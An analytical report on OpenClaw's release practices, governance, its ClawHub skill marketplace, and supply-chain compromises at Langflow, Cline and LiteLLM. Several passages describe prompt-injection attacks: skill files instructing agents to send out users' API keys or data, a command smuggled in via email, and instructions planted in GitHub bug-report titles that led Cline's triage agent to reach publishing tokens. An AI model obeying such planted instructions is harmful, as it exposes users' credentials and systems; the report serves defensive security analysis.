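The operator published a release with a single command that pushed a tag, a label marking one point in the code's history. An automated job then published that code on npm. Stable versions went straight to "latest", the channel that ordinary users follow. The job refused a tag if the version number didn't match the code, if the code wasn't on the main branch, or if the date in the version was more than two days off. These rules catch accidental errors. The operator also had to run the project's tests and a quick trial installation, but a longer trial, in which a fresh installation made real tool calls, was optional. If a fix came in late, the operator could move the tag to the newer code.

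This was a reasonable and fast way to run a weekend project. OpenClaw put out 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days.

### The faulty releases of April 2026

The trouble began around version 2026.4.24 and was obvious by 2026.4.29. Version numbers were dates at the time, so it lasted at least five days. In an apology titled *OpenClaw Had a Rough Week*, OpenClaw says that gateways slowed down, some installations got stuck repeatedly trying to repair the packages their plugins needed, connections to Discord, Telegram and WhatsApp got worse, and people went back to older versions.

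The cause was a security improvement. Attackers had recently compromised Axios, a popular JavaScript package. OpenClaw didn't depend on Axios directly, but it did depend on packages that pulled in further packages, some of which run scripts during installation. Any of them could have carried an attack onto users' machines. Steinberger therefore began to move optional parts, such as the connections to messaging services, out of the core and into plugins, so that someone who doesn't use Discord would no longer need to install the Discord code or its dependencies.

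For several releases the move was only half done. Many plugins still came with the core, and the gateway checked and repaired their packages whenever it started or updated. A fault in a plugin the user might never have wanted could then hold up the whole program. Steinberger wrote that he had underestimated how hard the change would be.

The damage to security came from the downgrades. Version 2026.4.23, the last one before the trouble, contained the fix that stopped an agent from changing settings reserved for its operator, but users who went back even one day further lost it. Users who downgraded had also learned that updating was risky, and OpenClaw was publishing about five advisories a day at the time, so staying on an old version for even a week meant missing many fixes.

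Steinberger blamed the organisation as well as the code. He wrote that OpenClaw was "still too founder-driven" and that he was doing too much of the release, review, packaging and support work himself. He promised a real team, a different release process, and a version updated less often for people who wanted one.

### Who approves a release, and what a script checks

The scripted checks came first. By May, according to that month's version of OpenClaw's *Release policy*, one command started all the tests for a release. They covered the source code, the finished package, installation on different operating systems, and live conversations over services such as Telegram. One group of tests upgraded old installations to the new version. The old versions always included 2026.4.23 and 2026.5.2, released just before and just after the bad week, so the tests would have a good chance of catching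 a repeat of April's failure.

That group was still optional in May. By July it was required for stable releases, and the maintainers had also added rollback drills. The October version of OpenClaw's *Release policy* is stricter still.

| | March 2026 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where a stable version goes first | "latest" | "beta", by default | "beta", normally |
| Long-running tests | Optional | Optional | Required |
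| Correcting a published version | The operator can move the tag | Maintainers issue a new beta number | Maintainers always issue a new version |

Under the October rules, somebody has to classify every failed test as a real problem or as a "flake", a test that fails at random. Maintainers may rerun a flake at most twice, and if the job still fails, the release stops. Nobody can waive a failure. Tags must be signed, and for the official plugins, the package published to npm must be byte-for-byte identical to the one that passed the tests. This would have made an altered archive like Jia Tan's harder to publish.

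It is harder to establish whether a second person has to agree to a release. The October policy lets a "release lead" decide what to do about failed tests. It mentions approvals but doesn't require them to come from someone other than the person who prepared the release. The instructions for handling credentials remain in a private manual. OpenClaw's *Release Branches*, a page of maintainer notes from around June whose official status is unclear, tells developers to "Tag Peter" when they want a fix in the next release. This means the developer who writes a fix usually doesn't decide whether to ship it, which is an improvement, but the decision was still going to the same man. SkillsMP's *release-openclaw-maintainer*, a copy of the project's release instructions from the same month, also refers to "Peter-owned" credentials.

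Under the October policy, a known vulnerability in a package that OpenClaw depends on never delays a release. The maintainers record it, publish anyway, and fix it afterwards. Only known malware stops publication. The rule makes sense for a project with hundreds of its own flaws to fix, because otherwise a minor vulnerability in someone else's package could delay an urgent fix. But it applies to findings "at any severity", so the maintainers can knowingly ship a critical flaw in a dependency, and operators find out only if they open the report attached to the release.

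### One month of support

Many organisations want a version that changes only for repairs, rather than a new version every two days. OpenClaw introduced "extended-stable" versions for them in *On the Road to LTS* (long-term support). Once a month, the maintainers take an older version and add backports, which are fixes from newer versions. The first extended-stable version, 2026.6.33, combined version 2026.6.11 with later security and reliability fixes. Further repairs are released as 2026.6.34 and so on.

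Maintainers support each of these lines until the next one appears, "for a minimum of one month". The October policy instead says that a line retires when the main version moves into the next calendar month. On a strict reading, an August line published in the middle of September would retire after two weeks if the first October version came out on the 1st. The July copy of OpenClaw's *Release policy* allowed maintainers to go on patching a line for longer but didn't require it, so an organisation can't plan around that extra support.

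Even a full month of support is too short for many organisations. The bank in the AutoGen example took 40 days to get a fix through its release process. At that pace it would still be testing one OpenClaw line when support for it ended, and would have to start again with the next. An organisation that tests for two weeks could keep up, but it would migrate twelve times a year and spend about half its time on a version that it hadn't finished testing or that was about to lose support.

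Other projects offer more support for older versions than OpenClaw, which supports one line besides its newest version. Cosmos Labs promises in its security policy to maintain each family of its blockchain software for a year, and longer if the successor is late. LiteLLM is a program that passes requests on to many companies' models. *Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot* (2026) commits its developers to supporting their four latest stable lines at once, so a user who skips a version still gets fixes.

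A longer promise would mean a lot more work for OpenClaw's maintainers, though. For each backport, they have to check whether the old code has the flaw, adapt the fix and test the result, and OpenClaw's code changes so fast that it soon stops resembling its older versions. The maintainers do seem to be doing this work, as they backported the Trail of Bits fixes to the July line even though the code had changed enormously since.

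The channel has two other limits. It covers the gateway, the official plugins on npm and the ready-made Docker images, but not the phone and desktop apps. And OpenClaw's *Release channels* explains that an extended-stable installation never updates itself. It can display a hint that a new version exists, but a person has to install it. Cautious administrators like to choose when to update, but a backported fix doesn't help an organisation where nobody looks at the hints.

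### Version 2.0 and its defaults

OpenClaw's releases stopped for nearly seven weeks in mid-July 2026. The next version was 2026.8.1, which its developers called 2.0. According to their announcement, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, they used the pause to rework both the program and how they ship it, because the volume of work had outgrown both. They also wanted to avoid releasing an update that broke users' existing setups.

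The pause probably made the release more reliable, but it also created a security risk. If a security fix was merged in the first week of the pause, attackers could have read it in OpenClaw's public repository for six weeks before users of "latest" received it, unless the maintainers sent it out some other way.

The release contained more than 16,000 pull requests, about half of all those ever merged into OpenClaw. They came from 933 people, 569 of whom had never contributed before. The pull requests averaged more than 300 a day over the seven weeks, and at five minutes each, one person would need over 25 hours to read a day's worth. The maintainers share the work and automate some of it. Val Alexander, one of the maintainers whom GitHub interviewed, has GitHub's Copilot review every pull request that comes from an AI. The maintainers had also been treating merged pull requests as a sign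 that a contributor was trustworthy, but Vincent Koc, now the foundation's chief architect, recalled people faking that record by copying other contributors' pull requests.

Version 2.0 improved several defaults. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that setup now refuses to put a gateway on a network without authentication. Earlier versions left that choice to the operator. Strangers who send the agent a direct message still need the owner's approval, according to OpenClaw's README.

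Pogorelec has reservations about what the new features seem to promise. Several people can now work in one session, and its owner decides who may read, suggest or take part, but OpenClaw's developers say these controls are not a security boundary. Incognito mode keeps a conversation out of the stored history, but the model provider still receives every message, the agent's tools can still write files, and whoever runs the gateway can watch live. The browser app also keeps part of the conversation unencrypted on the computer so that it can start faster. All of this is documented, but a person who clicks "incognito" is unlikely to have read it.

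The upgrade also made downgrading harder, because it moved conversations into a database that older versions can't read. A user who downgrades has to restore the old files first and can't see any conversation started since the upgrade. In April, users had got around problems by downgrading. The developers have since worked on making that less necessary. OpenClaw's notes for version 2026.8.2 mention more dependable upgrades, and *v2026.9.1* describes updates that stop before a known problem can leave the program unable to restart.

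OpenClaw still has its oldest default, which runs tools in the owner's main session directly on the computer unless the owner sets up a sandbox. Steinberger told GitHub that it is hard to balance convenience with a default that is safe enough, and users complained when the maintainers restricted which files an agent could reach. Maintainers hear these complaints easily, but the people whose mail an unrestricted agent might one day leak haven't noticed anything to complain about yet.

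### How many installations are open to the internet

The refusal to install without authentication matters because many people had installed without it, though how many is uncertain. The internet-scanning company Censys found 21,639 publicly reachable installations on 31 January 2026. Press reports from mid-February, cited by flyingpenguin, put the number above 135,000. A May headline on OpenClaw News, a site written by an AI assistant, mentions 245,000 exposed servers in connection with four flaws that the security company Cyera had found, but gives no method for the count.

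OpenClaw's rapid growth explains part of the increase, and differences in how machines were counted probably explain another part. A list of addresses collected over several weeks gives a higher count than a single-day scan, because home connections change address and the same installation can be counted several times. Scans also can't always distinguish real agents from decoys that researchers set up to study attackers.

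"Exposed" can also mean different things. Some 50,000 of February's 135,000 installations were reachable but required a password or token, so they were at risk mainly if they ran an old version whose login could be bypassed. A count of outdated installations would be more useful than a count of reachable ones, but it is harder to make because a well-configured gateway doesn't reveal its version to outsiders. The 245,000 figure is best treated as a rumour. The February figures are good enough to show that tens of thousands of people had left an agent open to anyone who found it.

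New defaults don't reach those people quickly. The check in version 2.0 runs during setup, so a gateway that somebody put online in February and forgot about stays as it was.

### The foundation and who could overrule Steinberger

For its first months, OpenClaw had no institution that could have noticed or fixed these problems. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, trace its governance from a single maintainer, through a few weeks as a community project without a steering committee or security response team, to the foundation Steinberger promised when he joined OpenAI in February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that day that OpenClaw would live in a foundation as a project "that OpenAI will continue to support", as Mijares Torres reported.

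Setting up the foundation took until July. *OpenClaw Foundation*, a third party's notes on Steinberger's April talk, says he modelled it on the foundation behind Ghostty, a terminal program, and was then waiting for an American bank account. The notes give its main purposes as paying full-time maintainers and preventing any one company (people had OpenAI in mind) from owning the project or appearing to.

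The foundation is a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, but that status does not determine its duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. OpenClaw's July announcement names ten employees, six of them engineers. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, and the announcement also names OpenAI, Offline Holdings and the Lobster Computer Company as major donors. Several companies contribute work, whether or not they also give money. Red Hat has a team working on OpenClaw that includes a core maintainer. Tencent added full-time maintainers for security and stability, and a direct channel for OpenClaw to exchange vulnerability information with Tencent's security staff.

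NVIDIA and Microsoft have built well-known products on OpenClaw's code. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw with the company's open models and OpenShell, a runtime meant to limit what the agent can do. Siemens and the chip-design company Cadence are among the firms using NemoClaw to build engineering agents. Microsoft's Scout gives office workers agents that run continuously, each with its own identity, so that a company can in principle distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's. Both products add protection that OpenClaw's ordinary users have to arrange for themselves. An organisation that needs more than one month of support might also do better to buy such a product, if the vendor's contract promises more.

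The foundation's announcement promises neutrality ("the Switzerland of AI") but also states that "Peter keeps making the calls". This was the plan as early as March, when Dave Morin, an investor and the first outsider on the foundation's board, explained the project in the This Week in Startups podcast episode *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026). The episode's summary states that Steinberger "retains directional control".

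Formally, the board could overrule him, because the directors of an American non-profit control its money and staff, and no donor owns a share of it. But the July announcement, signed "Dave & Peter", lists employees, donors and partners, not directors. It also doesn't name the members of the technical steering committee that the foundation reportedly has. Morin's investment firm is called Offline Ventures, and one of the major donors is called Offline Holdings. If the two are connected, Morin, the best-known outside director, is also close to a funder. American charities of any size have to publish an annual return naming their directors, so the names will eventually be public.

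Even a vote by OpenClaw's board might not be enough to force a change. Microsoft employed most of AutoGen's team and still lost the package name. If Steinberger refused the board's order, the outcome would depend on who holds the rights to the npm package, the GitHub organisation, the signing keys and the name, none of which the announcement mentions. If Steinberger holds them, the board couldn't publish a release, though it could stop paying people.

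OpenAI has a stronger position than an ordinary donor because it pays Steinberger's salary and also provides a security tool and computing power for running models. It can influence the project without giving orders. For example, the maintainers might have to choose between a safeguard that slows every model and one that works well only with OpenAI's models. Steinberger could sincerely prefer the second because he knows it best, and nobody could tell whether his employer had influenced his choice.

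Steinberger answers that OpenAI hired him and didn't hire OpenClaw. Some of the evidence supports him. During setup, version 2.0 accepts a Claude subscription as readily as a ChatGPT one, and it also accepts models that run on the user's own computer. The October release checks include live tests against both Anthropic's and OpenAI's services, and a failure in either blocks the release, whereas in May the quickest set of tests covered no provider except OpenAI. The paid engineers work for the foundation, and the maintainers GitHub interviewed include people from Red Hat and several small companies. The licence also lets anyone fork the code if OpenAI took over.

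OpenClaw seems to be independent in that its code serves OpenAI's competitors, but nobody free of ties to OpenAI can overrule Steinberger. The foundation could fix most of this with little effort by publishing the names of its directors, taking formal ownership of the package and the keys, and having someone other than Steinberger decide questions that affect OpenAI. The worst case for users is probably an honest mistake that goes unchecked, rather than a corrupt decision. In April, OpenClaw's founder made such a mistake about a good idea, and nobody stopped the releases for five days.

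### Langflow, which belongs to a company

Langflow, a visual tool for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen, has had a corporate owner throughout its worst security problems. The database company DataStax bought the start-up behind it in 2024, and IBM completed its purchase of DataStax in May 2025. An owner like this can assign employees to read vulnerability reports, and it has lawyers as well as a reputation to protect.

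The first of two serious flaws, CVE-2025-3248, was in a function that checked whether a user's Python code was valid. Langflow checked the code by running the definitions in it. Python evaluates some parts of a definition, such as the default values of its inputs, as soon as it reads them, so an attacker could hide a command there and the server would run it without requiring a login. Langflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0, at the end of March 2025, and the security company Horizon3.ai published the details on 9 April. On 5 May CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are using.

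The second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was much like the first. Langflow lets people publish an agent that visitors can use without an account. A visitor could send a replacement for the published agent, containing their own Python code, and the server would run it. The advisory came out on 17 March 2026. The security company Sysdig recorded the first attacks about 20 hours later, before anyone had published a working example, so the attackers had presumably worked out the method from the advisory. CISA added this flaw to its catalogue on 25 March.

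| Langflow flaw | Public details | In CISA's catalogue | Days between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-3248 | 9 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 26 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 8 |

The dates in the catalogue show when CISA had evidence of attacks, and the attacks themselves begin earlier.

IBM's ownership of Langflow seems to have helped little. The same basic mistake, running a stranger's code without checking who they are, turned up again within a year. Ownership also gave most users no rights, because Langflow is free under the same kind of licence as OpenClaw. CISA's catalogue requires federal agencies, as operators, to repair a listed flaw by a deadline, but it places no obligation on IBM.

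The comparison isn't quite fair to Langflow. People often run it as a server that others are meant to reach, while an OpenClaw gateway normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so the same flaw is easier to attack in Langflow. IBM's engineers may also have found and fixed flaws before anyone else noticed them, and those wouldn't appear in CISA's catalogue. Having an owner clearly does give people someone to question. A journalist or a customer can ask IBM why the mistake came back, and IBM can't reply that it only maintains Langflow in its spare time.

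The 20 hours matter for OpenClaw too, because a month of support doesn't protect users from an attack that starts the next day unless somebody installs the fix that same day. On OpenClaw's extended-stable channel, which is meant for the most careful organisations, a person has to see the hint and install the fix themselves.

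## ClawHub and the safety of add-ons written by strangers

OpenClaw's maintainers decide what goes into a release, but users can add skills that strangers wrote. A skill might let an agent summarise videos or track a cryptocurrency wallet. ClawHub, the project's public marketplace for skills, had about 2,900 of them at the start of February 2026 and over 67,000 by the end of May.

### From a stranger's file to a running agent

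Every skill has a text file called SKILL.md, which contains a short description followed by instructions in ordinary language. The author can also add scripts and reference material. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, downloaded all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March and found executable code in 44.3%. The rest were only text.

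According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an author needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill on ClawHub. Installing a skill copies its files onto the user's computer. The agent first reads only the description. If a request seems to match it, the agent loads the full instructions into the same stream of text as the user's own words, and can use any of its tools to follow them. VirusTotal (2026), a Google-owned service that checks files for malware, warned that without a sandbox the damage could extend to basically the entire system.

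Suppose a calendar skill instructs the agent to attach a settings file to each request "so that support can help", and the file contains the user's API keys. A scanner that looks for malicious code would find none, because the agent would send the keys using its ordinary tools. Banning the instruction wouldn't work either, because it could be legitimate in a skill for filing bug reports. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue that trust in a skill depends on how well its stated purpose fits the authority it asks for.

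### ClawHavoc

The security company Koi published the first audit of ClawHub, *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, on 1 February 2026. Koi found that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious, and 335 of those seemed to come from one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The report is written in the voice of Alex, an OpenClaw agent belonging to the researcher Oren Yomtov, who validated the findings.

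Most of the campaign's skills looked professional. Many posed as cryptocurrency tools or YouTube utilities, and 29 had names resembling ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped it. The skills themselves could be free of malware because the "Prerequisites" section of their instructions told the user to install another program first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't open. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command into the terminal, and the command fetched the malware from the attackers' server.

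The Mac program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys, Telegram sessions and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. A few skills outside the main campaign worked differently. One, called rankaj and disguised as a weather tool, read the agent's settings file and sent its contents to an outside address.

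By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, including fake security scanners, among more than 10,700. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a higher count by the Chinese security company Antiy, which by 5 February had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The two companies probably counted differently. For instance, only one may have included skills that ClawHub had already removed.

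The attackers began uploading the skills in late January, but it is less clear how long the skills stayed up. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that many remained available after the first takedowns, with thousands of downloads. Koi had given ClawHub's security team a full list of the malicious skills in its first audit for removal. Koi doesn't estimate how many people lost data, and download counts are a poor guide because attackers can inflate them.

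### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

The best-known statistic about skills is that 26% of about 31,000 had at least one vulnerability. That figure combines malicious skills, whose authors mean harm, with vulnerable ones, whose authors may have made an honest mistake that someone else can exploit.

Wang and colleagues credit this figure to Cisco, but Cisco's Chang, Narajala and Habler cite it only as "recent research". Their own test covered a single skill, "What Would Elon Do?", which instructed the agent to silently send data to a server belonging to the skill's author. Somebody had inflated the skill's popularity until it ranked first in the marketplace.

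The 26% comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026). In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and analysed 31,132 after removing duplicates and unusable entries. Their program combined a search for risky code with a language-model classifier, and flagged 8,126 skills. When tested on skills labelled by hand, 86.7% of its flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the real cases. If those rates hold for the whole sample, the true number is about 8,126 × 0.867 / 0.825, or 8,540 skills, which is 27%. The estimate therefore depends more on how the study defines a risky skill than on the program's errors, which nearly cancel out.

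Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" to cover deliberate theft, careless code, and patterns that could enable harm. A skill can count as vulnerable because it doesn't fix the version of a library it uses. Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns that the researchers thought strongly suggested malice, and these patterns don't prove it. *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports that a later study by Liu's group collected 98,380 skills and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157.

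Li and colleagues looked only for honest mistakes. They scanned all of ClawHub, reviewed 3,428 flagged cases by hand, and confirmed at least one exploitable flaw or leak in 381 skills. In one travel skill, the agent copies a city name from an email into a command. An attacker can send an email with their own command in place of the city name, and the computer may run it.

| What researchers counted | Skills examined | Found | Share |
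| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious skills on ClawHub, around 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Any risky pattern, two other marketplaces | 31,132 | 8,126 | 26.1% |
| Confirmed malicious behaviour, public registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |
| Honest flaws confirmed by hand, ClawHub in March | 48,682 | 381 | 0.8% |
| "Suspicious" in ClawHub's automated review, 31 May | 67,453 | 25,504 | 37.8% |
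| "Malicious" in the same review | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

Koi counted malicious skills at the height of a campaign, while the later count covers skills that were public after months of removals, so the fall from 11.9% to 0.3% doesn't mean that ClawHub became forty times safer. The skills in the last two rows, from Koc and colleagues, were also classified by a language model, not by people. The researchers, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, were studying how much scanners disagree and did not try to estimate how common malicious skills are. Still, a user browsing ClawHub in May was far more likely to find a clumsy or overpowered skill than a malicious one.

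For many of the clumsy skills, the most effective repair is in the agent's runtime. Li and colleagues ran 200 flagged skills with a test agent and gave it hostile content to process. The agent executed the attacker's command in 97 cases, but in 95 of these it had pasted the command into its own shell, which ran it before the skill started. When they repeated the 97 cases with a tool that treats such text as plain data, only 10 attacks worked. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small and very old model, so the exact rates won't carry over to current agents. But the people who write an agent's runtime could make this change once, while ClawHub would have to persuade thousands of authors to fix their skills.

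### How ClawHub's screening developed

On 7 February, six days after Koi's report, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub. ClawHub packs each skill's files into an archive and computes its fingerprint. If VirusTotal doesn't already have an analysis for that fingerprint, ClawHub uploads the archive, and a Gemini model reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they do. ClawHub approves skills that the model rates benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily in case a clean skill becomes malicious.

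The announcement called this "not a silver bullet" and conceded that a skill could give harmful orders in plain language without triggering a virus signature. It also told authors to expect some false positives. In April, Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reported newer attacks on ClawHub that were harder to detect than the known samples.

In June, OpenClaw described a broader system, built with NVIDIA. A program called ClawScan gives a coding agent the results of three scanners: VirusTotal, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, and a search for dangerous code patterns. SkillSpector looks for hidden instructions and for mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and what it does. The agent also considers the publisher's history, then rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious before it appears in the catalogue. Each skill gets a card listing its publisher and what it can do.

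Of the skills that were flagged, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner, though the developers had expected the scanners to agree. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 14. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills, mostly because the skills had a lot of power. By late November, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* no longer listed VirusTotal as part of an audit, only SkillSpector, a Tencent scanner and ClawScan's own analysis. If ClawHub has stopped using VirusTotal, it has given up the scanner that best matched its malicious verdicts.

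The publisher rules address several of ClawHavoc's methods. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* prohibits disguised install commands, inflated download counts and floods of near-identical listings, and doesn't guarantee publishers a warning before a ban. It also prohibits installers that download a script and immediately run it, unless people can readily review what they do. Li and colleagues found instructions to download and immediately run a script in 445 skills, though many of the developers were probably copying a common practice from other software.

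Any signed-in user can report a skill. Moderators can hide it or suspend its publisher, who can appeal.

### What screening costs honest authors

Steinberger wrote in his spring post on OpenClaw's security that the team had closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in one month. Around 460 of them, almost two thirds, were appeals from authors whose skills the automated scanner had wrongly flagged as "suspicious". If each appeal took 20 minutes, the team would have spent about 153 hours on them, close to a month of full-time work that could not go toward looking for malicious skills.

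Some false warnings are unavoidable when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 30 of 10,000 skills are malicious, roughly the share in ClawHub's May review, and a scanner catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the legitimate ones. It flags 27 malicious skills and about 499 legitimate ones, so about 19 out of 20 warnings are wrong. A stricter scanner would catch at most three more malicious skills and may wrongly flag hundreds more legitimate ones.

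The May listing for ClawHub's *Skill Publish* (2026), a skill that helps people publish other skills, shows how this happens. The automated analysis labelled the skill suspicious because an agent might pass a badly formed name to a shell command, even though it found no encouragement of anything malicious and cited the skill's "strong emphasis on sanitization and user approval". The page also displayed an overall "Pass", which would not have made the result clearer to users.

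A skill flagged as suspicious stays listed but loses users who take the warning seriously. If the scanner calls a skill malicious, all downloads stop at once, and the author has to read the scan results, change the skill and upload a new version. A company can assign someone to do that, but a hobbyist who shared a recipe planner may give up. The 460 don't include authors who gave up or never noticed the flag, so we can't use the number of appeals to judge how often the scanner was wrong.

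Frequent warnings also hurt users, because people learn to click past a warning that appears on more than a third of a marketplace's skills. The newer labels are better in this respect because they separate how much power a skill has from how worried a user should be. A skill that posts to someone's account can be marked "Review" with medium risk without suggesting that its author is dishonest.

### What the host owes

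In March 2026 Steinberger complained that automated requests to ClawHub had raised his server costs. According to TechNode's *Tencent responds to OpenClaw SkillHub dispute* (2026), Tencent, which ran a Chinese copy of the marketplace, replied that it had taken only about 1 GB from the original in a week. Tencent's maintainers later did some of their work on ClawHub, and the software company Convex helped run it. But in its first months ClawHub depended almost entirely on Steinberger's generosity, and it is hard to argue that he owed strangers an inspection of every file they uploaded.

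Besides storing files, though, ClawHub ranked skills, displayed their popularity and made them easy for an agent to install. "What Would Elon Do?" reached first place in that ranking. A host that recommends skills should make its recommendations hard to forge, even if it can't check the skills themselves. It can also limit how many skills each account publishes, and neither measure requires a security team. ClawHub's authors had published fewer than three skills each on average by March, so a limit of five a day would have affected few of them, while the account with 677 malicious skills would have needed 136 days to publish them.

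The big package registries don't promise much more than ClawHub does. Anyone can publish on npm or PyPI without a person reviewing the code first, both provide packages without a warranty, and both deal with malware mainly by removing it once it is found. Liu and colleagues rate the vetting of both npm packages and skills as "minimal". ClawHub now puts a safety verdict on each listing, which is more than a package registry usually offers. It also takes on more responsibility by doing so, because people will rely on a "Pass" even though the documentation says it isn't a guarantee.

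OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* tells people who find an honest mistake in a skill to report it to the skill's author, and says that ClawHub "does not maintain or patch" other people's code. This rule is normal for a registry, but it works only if authors respond. Six months after their first scan, Li and colleagues checked the skills that used outdated libraries with known flaws. More than half had released a new version, but authors had removed or updated the faulty library in only 1.7% of cases. Of the 381 skills with confirmed risks, 83% were still listed, although the researchers had reported the confirmed vulnerabilities to the registry's operators. Li and colleagues recommend that ClawHub publish advisories for such skills, which would at least warn users without requiring ClawHub to repair anything.

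People who have already installed a malicious skill need a warning most. Blocking a listing protects future users, but it doesn't remove the skill from computers that already have it or undo the theft of passwords. OpenClaw's moderation rules explain what happens to the listing and the publisher, but don't mention telling earlier users. In February, Koi released a free skill that checks the skills on a user's machine against Koi's list of malicious ones. OpenClaw could build the same check into the gateway, so that users wouldn't have to find and trust another skill.

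## Stolen publishing rights at Cline and LiteLLM

Unlike a malicious skill, which reaches only people who choose to install it, a malicious update can reach everyone who already has the program. Jia Tan earned the right to publish xz through two years of useful work, but in February and March 2026, attackers used stolen access to publish altered versions of three popular packages.

### Cline's unanswered report

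Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations, developed by a company of the same name. It runs mainly inside code editors, but the company also publishes a command-line tool on npm. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an AI agent running on Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands while handling it.

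The security researcher Adnan Khan found the problem within days. He explains in *Clinejection* that a stranger could put instructions in the title of a bug report, have the agent carry them out, and reach the automated job that published Cline's nightly test versions. The job held publishing tokens, secret codes that a registry accepts in place of a login. The same tokens could also publish Cline's regular releases.

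Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private form and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, to the chief executive on 18 January and to the company again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026).

By then somebody else had used the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted bug report from 28 January containing the same kind of instructions. Whoever filed it had probably copied them from tests that Khan had run on a public copy of Cline's repository. Khan could have kept that copy private, but Cline had had his report for 27 days and could have prevented the theft by switching off one automated job.

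Cline then deleted the wrong npm token while replacing its credentials. npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens listed no active ones, although the exposed token still worked. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they held valid Cline credentials, and he passed this on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything, but a test login with the exposed token would have shown that it was still valid.

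On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The only change was an added instruction to install the latest version of OpenClaw. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated the bad one at 11:30, according to its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). Deprecating a version on npm adds a warning but doesn't remove the file, which was still available when Plate analysed it in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (2026).

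*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* cites a normal rate of around 90,000 a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, so nearly everyone who downloaded the tool that morning seems to have received the altered version.

Cline rated the incident "low" in severity, while Bargury thought the severity was as high as possible. The low rating fits the damage, because OpenClaw isn't malware and Plate found that the installation didn't start its gateway. Likhith's warning about the token-stealing flaw in OpenClaw didn't apply either, because "latest" had included the fix since 30 January. But whoever held the token could have published anything, so Cline's users were lucky that the attacker chose OpenClaw.

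### LiteLLM and its security scanner

LiteLLM passes requests to many companies' models, so it often holds API keys for several of those companies. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* lists CrewAI, Browser-Use and OpenHands among the agent frameworks that depend on LiteLLM. Many people therefore run LiteLLM without having chosen it.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, an attacker published version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM on PyPI, and version 1.82.8 shortly after. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker designed both versions to collect SSH keys, database passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and send them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

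Attackers had stolen LiteLLM's publishing credentials through Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems. LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy without fixing which version to use. *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) reports that attackers had compromised Trivy on 19 March. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), acknowledge that every step of the build shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for PyPI. The scanner could read those credentials, though it had no need to publish anything. Unlike Cline, LiteLLM isn't known to have ignored a report, and the closest thing to a warning was the attack on Trivy five days earlier.

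LiteLLM says the package was online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which blocks further downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible, since its staff imposed the quarantine and received the first report only 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 that day to check their machine.

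In that time people and automated systems downloaded the altered versions more than 119,000 times. At its usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, LiteLLM would have been installed roughly 258,000 times in those 152 minutes, so a little under half of all installations used the newest version. Most of the rest were pinned to an older one. LiteLLM's official Docker image also used pinned versions, and its users were unaffected.

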